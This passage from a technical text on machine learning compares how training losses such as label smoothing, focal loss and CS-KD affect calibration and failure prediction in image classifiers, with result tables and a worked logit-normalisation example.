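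Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that many training methods known for improving calibration make this ranking worse. The table gives AUROC in percent for separating correct predictions from errors:

| Data and network | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Mixup | Penalty on logits | CS-KD | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
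| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 90.76 | 90.70 | 86.93 | 87.19 | 85.89 | 81.89 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 93.24 | 91.86 | 91.18 | 91.08 | 88.13 | 85.30 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 92.87 | 92.31 | 91.17 | 91.40 | 88.02 | 84.45 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvMixer | 92.02 | 91.32 | 90.25 | 88.35 | 88.02 | 86.01 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 85.00 | 84.22 | 84.03 | 82.73 | 83.98 | 82.85 |

Cross-entropy had the highest AUROC in every row. Focal loss stayed within 1.4 points of it, while label smoothing was six to nine points lower on CIFAR-10.

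CS-KD, which seems similar to neighbourhood smoothing, penalises differences between the outputs for examples of the same class. It lowered AUROC by four to five points on CIFAR-10. The calculation for averaging suggests that this happened because CS-KD hides differences in difficulty within a class. Two photographs of dogs, for example, can have very different true chances of being classified correctly, but CS-KD pushes their outputs together. Neighbours in feature space are more likely to be equally difficult.

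Zhu and colleagues also report the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among answered cases, averaged as the system goes from answering only its most confident case to answering all of them. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, AURC was 1.0% with cross-entropy and 2.5% with label smoothing. Lower accuracy doesn't explain the increase, because nearly all of it remained after subtracting the best AURC possible at each network's accuracy.

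The harm depends on where a system sets its threshold. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, the same two networks accept almost the same share of errors, 45.0% and 44.8%. The harm must therefore occur at stricter thresholds, among the more confident predictions. It would barely affect a system that answers nearly everything, but it would affect one that acts automatically only on its most confident predictions.

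Zhu and colleagues suggest training networks to find flat minima, regions where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. They reason that a correct prediction with a wide margin stays correct under such changes, so flatness should come with a clearer gap between correct predictions and errors. They report that combining two techniques for finding flat minima improved both failure prediction and calibration.

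Horowitz and Gal's results are kinder to some of the training methods. These are their figures for the wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, before scaling:

| Training method | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | AURC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.84 | 87.71 | 6.13 |
| Focal loss | 78.47 | 86.88 | 5.75 |
| Label smoothing | 77.46 | 87.44 | 5.30 |
| Margin penalty | 77.40 | 87.47 | 6.02 |
| MMCE | 75.94 | 87.61 | 6.50 |
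| MDCA | 76.60 | 87.55 | 6.25 |
| Soft AvUC | 76.32 | 87.77 | 6.29 |
| Neighbourhood smoothing | 78.10 | 88.26 | 5.48 |

Label smoothing had the lowest AURC here, so it does not always harm selective classification. The two studies used different networks and training procedures, and either difference could explain the disagreement. NeSCal improved both measures over cross-entropy in all five image settings, which is better evidence of improved refinement than its ECE.

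An ordinary network is also hard to outperform with methods built specifically to express uncertainty. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, rejecting the most uncertain predictions first and averaging the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. A single ordinary network was highly competitive. The methods that beat it represented uncertainty in different ways, so Hofman and colleagues concluded that how the underlying ensemble (a group of networks that predict together) is built matters more than how uncertainty is represented. Two evidential methods, which train a network to output a distribution over class probabilities, consistently did worse than the ordinary network.

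### Why label smoothing disturbs the ranking

In 2024, Xia and colleagues found that label smoothing consistently worsened the ranking in selective classification across large tasks and several architectures. They traced the harm to the gradient on the largest logit. Smoothing adds $\alpha(1-1/K)$ to this gradient on a correct prediction, the same term that Xiong and colleagues blamed for weaker OOD detection, and subtracts $\alpha/K$ on an error. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the changes are +0.09 and −0.01, so smoothing pushes the top logit down on correct predictions and slightly up on errors. Averaged over inputs whose predictions are right with probability $\pi$, the change is $\alpha(\pi - 1/K)$, or 0.085 at $\pi = 0.95$ and 0.04 at $\pi = 0.5$. Smoothing therefore pushes the top logit down more when the prediction is more likely to be right.

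This explains why smoothing squeezes confidences together, but squeezing alone does not change their order, since confidence still rises with $\pi$ at the smoothed optimum. The order changes only because real networks make small errors in their outputs, which can swap easy and hard inputs once their confidences are close.

The repair that Xia and colleagues tested needs no retraining. It divides an input's largest logit by the length of its whole logit vector and uses the result as the confidence score. LogitNorm does a similar division during training, whereas this one happens afterwards. Consider two outputs with four classes, whose logits average zero:

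| Prediction | Logits | Softmax confidence | Largest logit divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (3, −1, −1, −1) | 0.948 | 0.866 |
| Wrong | (5, 1, −3, −3) | 0.981 | 0.754 |

Softmax confidence ranks the error higher because its logits are larger. Dividing each logit vector by its length removes this difference in size and leaves only the pattern of the logits. The first output then has the highest score possible with four classes because the logits of its wrong classes are all equal, while the second has a clear runner-up. Smoothing trains correct predictions towards equal logits for the wrong classes, so this pattern can still distinguish them from errors when the size of the top logit no longer does. Xia and colleagues found that the normalisation recovered much of the lost performance. The score only ranks predictions, so a system that needs probabilities must still calibrate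 them separately.

### The remaining case for changing the loss

Training-time methods don't need a separate set of labelled examples for fitting a temperature, which matters when labels are scarce. But the saving is often reduced because engineers still have to choose the strength of the loss. Horowitz and Gal used the same validation data to tune the losses as to fit the temperatures. Tuning can matter, since raising the smoothing strength from 0.05 to 0.1 doubled ECE in Liu and colleagues' experiments. However, engineers can choose a loss's strength and then retrain on all the labelled data, while a temperature fitted to one network may not suit the retrained one.

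A better argument for these losses is that they can change which class the network predicts and so improve accuracy, as label smoothing did on 20 Newsgroups and NeSCal did on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling leaves the predicted class unchanged, so it cannot improve accuracy.

The third argument concerns shifted data, where a temperature fitted to ordinary inputs may be wrong. Hekler and colleagues found that scaling made the underconfident EVA network worse on heavily corrupted images. Horowitz and Gal tested their networks on corrupted images too, without rescaling. The table gives ECE in percent, averaged over types and severities of corruption, for ResNet-50s:

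| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 15.89 | 21.36 | 22.21 |
| Focal loss | 8.89 | 12.83 | 13.88 |
| Label smoothing | 13.83 | 16.48 | 15.24 |
| Margin penalty | 14.50 | 19.79 | 14.08 |
| MMCE | 8.80 | 21.44 | 20.41 |
| MDCA | 16.25 | 21.53 | 22.13 |
| Soft AvUC | 16.45 | 21.18 | 22.83 |
| Neighbourhood smoothing | 15.99 | 18.58 | 17.17 |

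Focal loss cut the error by more than a third on all three datasets, while MDCA and soft AvUC made almost no difference. But corruption lowers accuracy sharply, from 94% to 72% for the cross-entropy network on CIFAR-10, so any method that reduces confidence is likely to help, including a temperature above 1. Some losses do better than *unscaled* cross-entropy under corruption, but these results don't show whether they would beat a cross-entropy network with a fitted temperature.

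Under difficult conditions, ECE can also fall while predictions get worse. When Horowitz and Gal randomised 40% of the CIFAR-100 training labels, NeSCal reduced a ResNet-50's ECE from 16.0% to 9.7%, but the network's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.0% and its log loss rose from 1.71 to 1.92.
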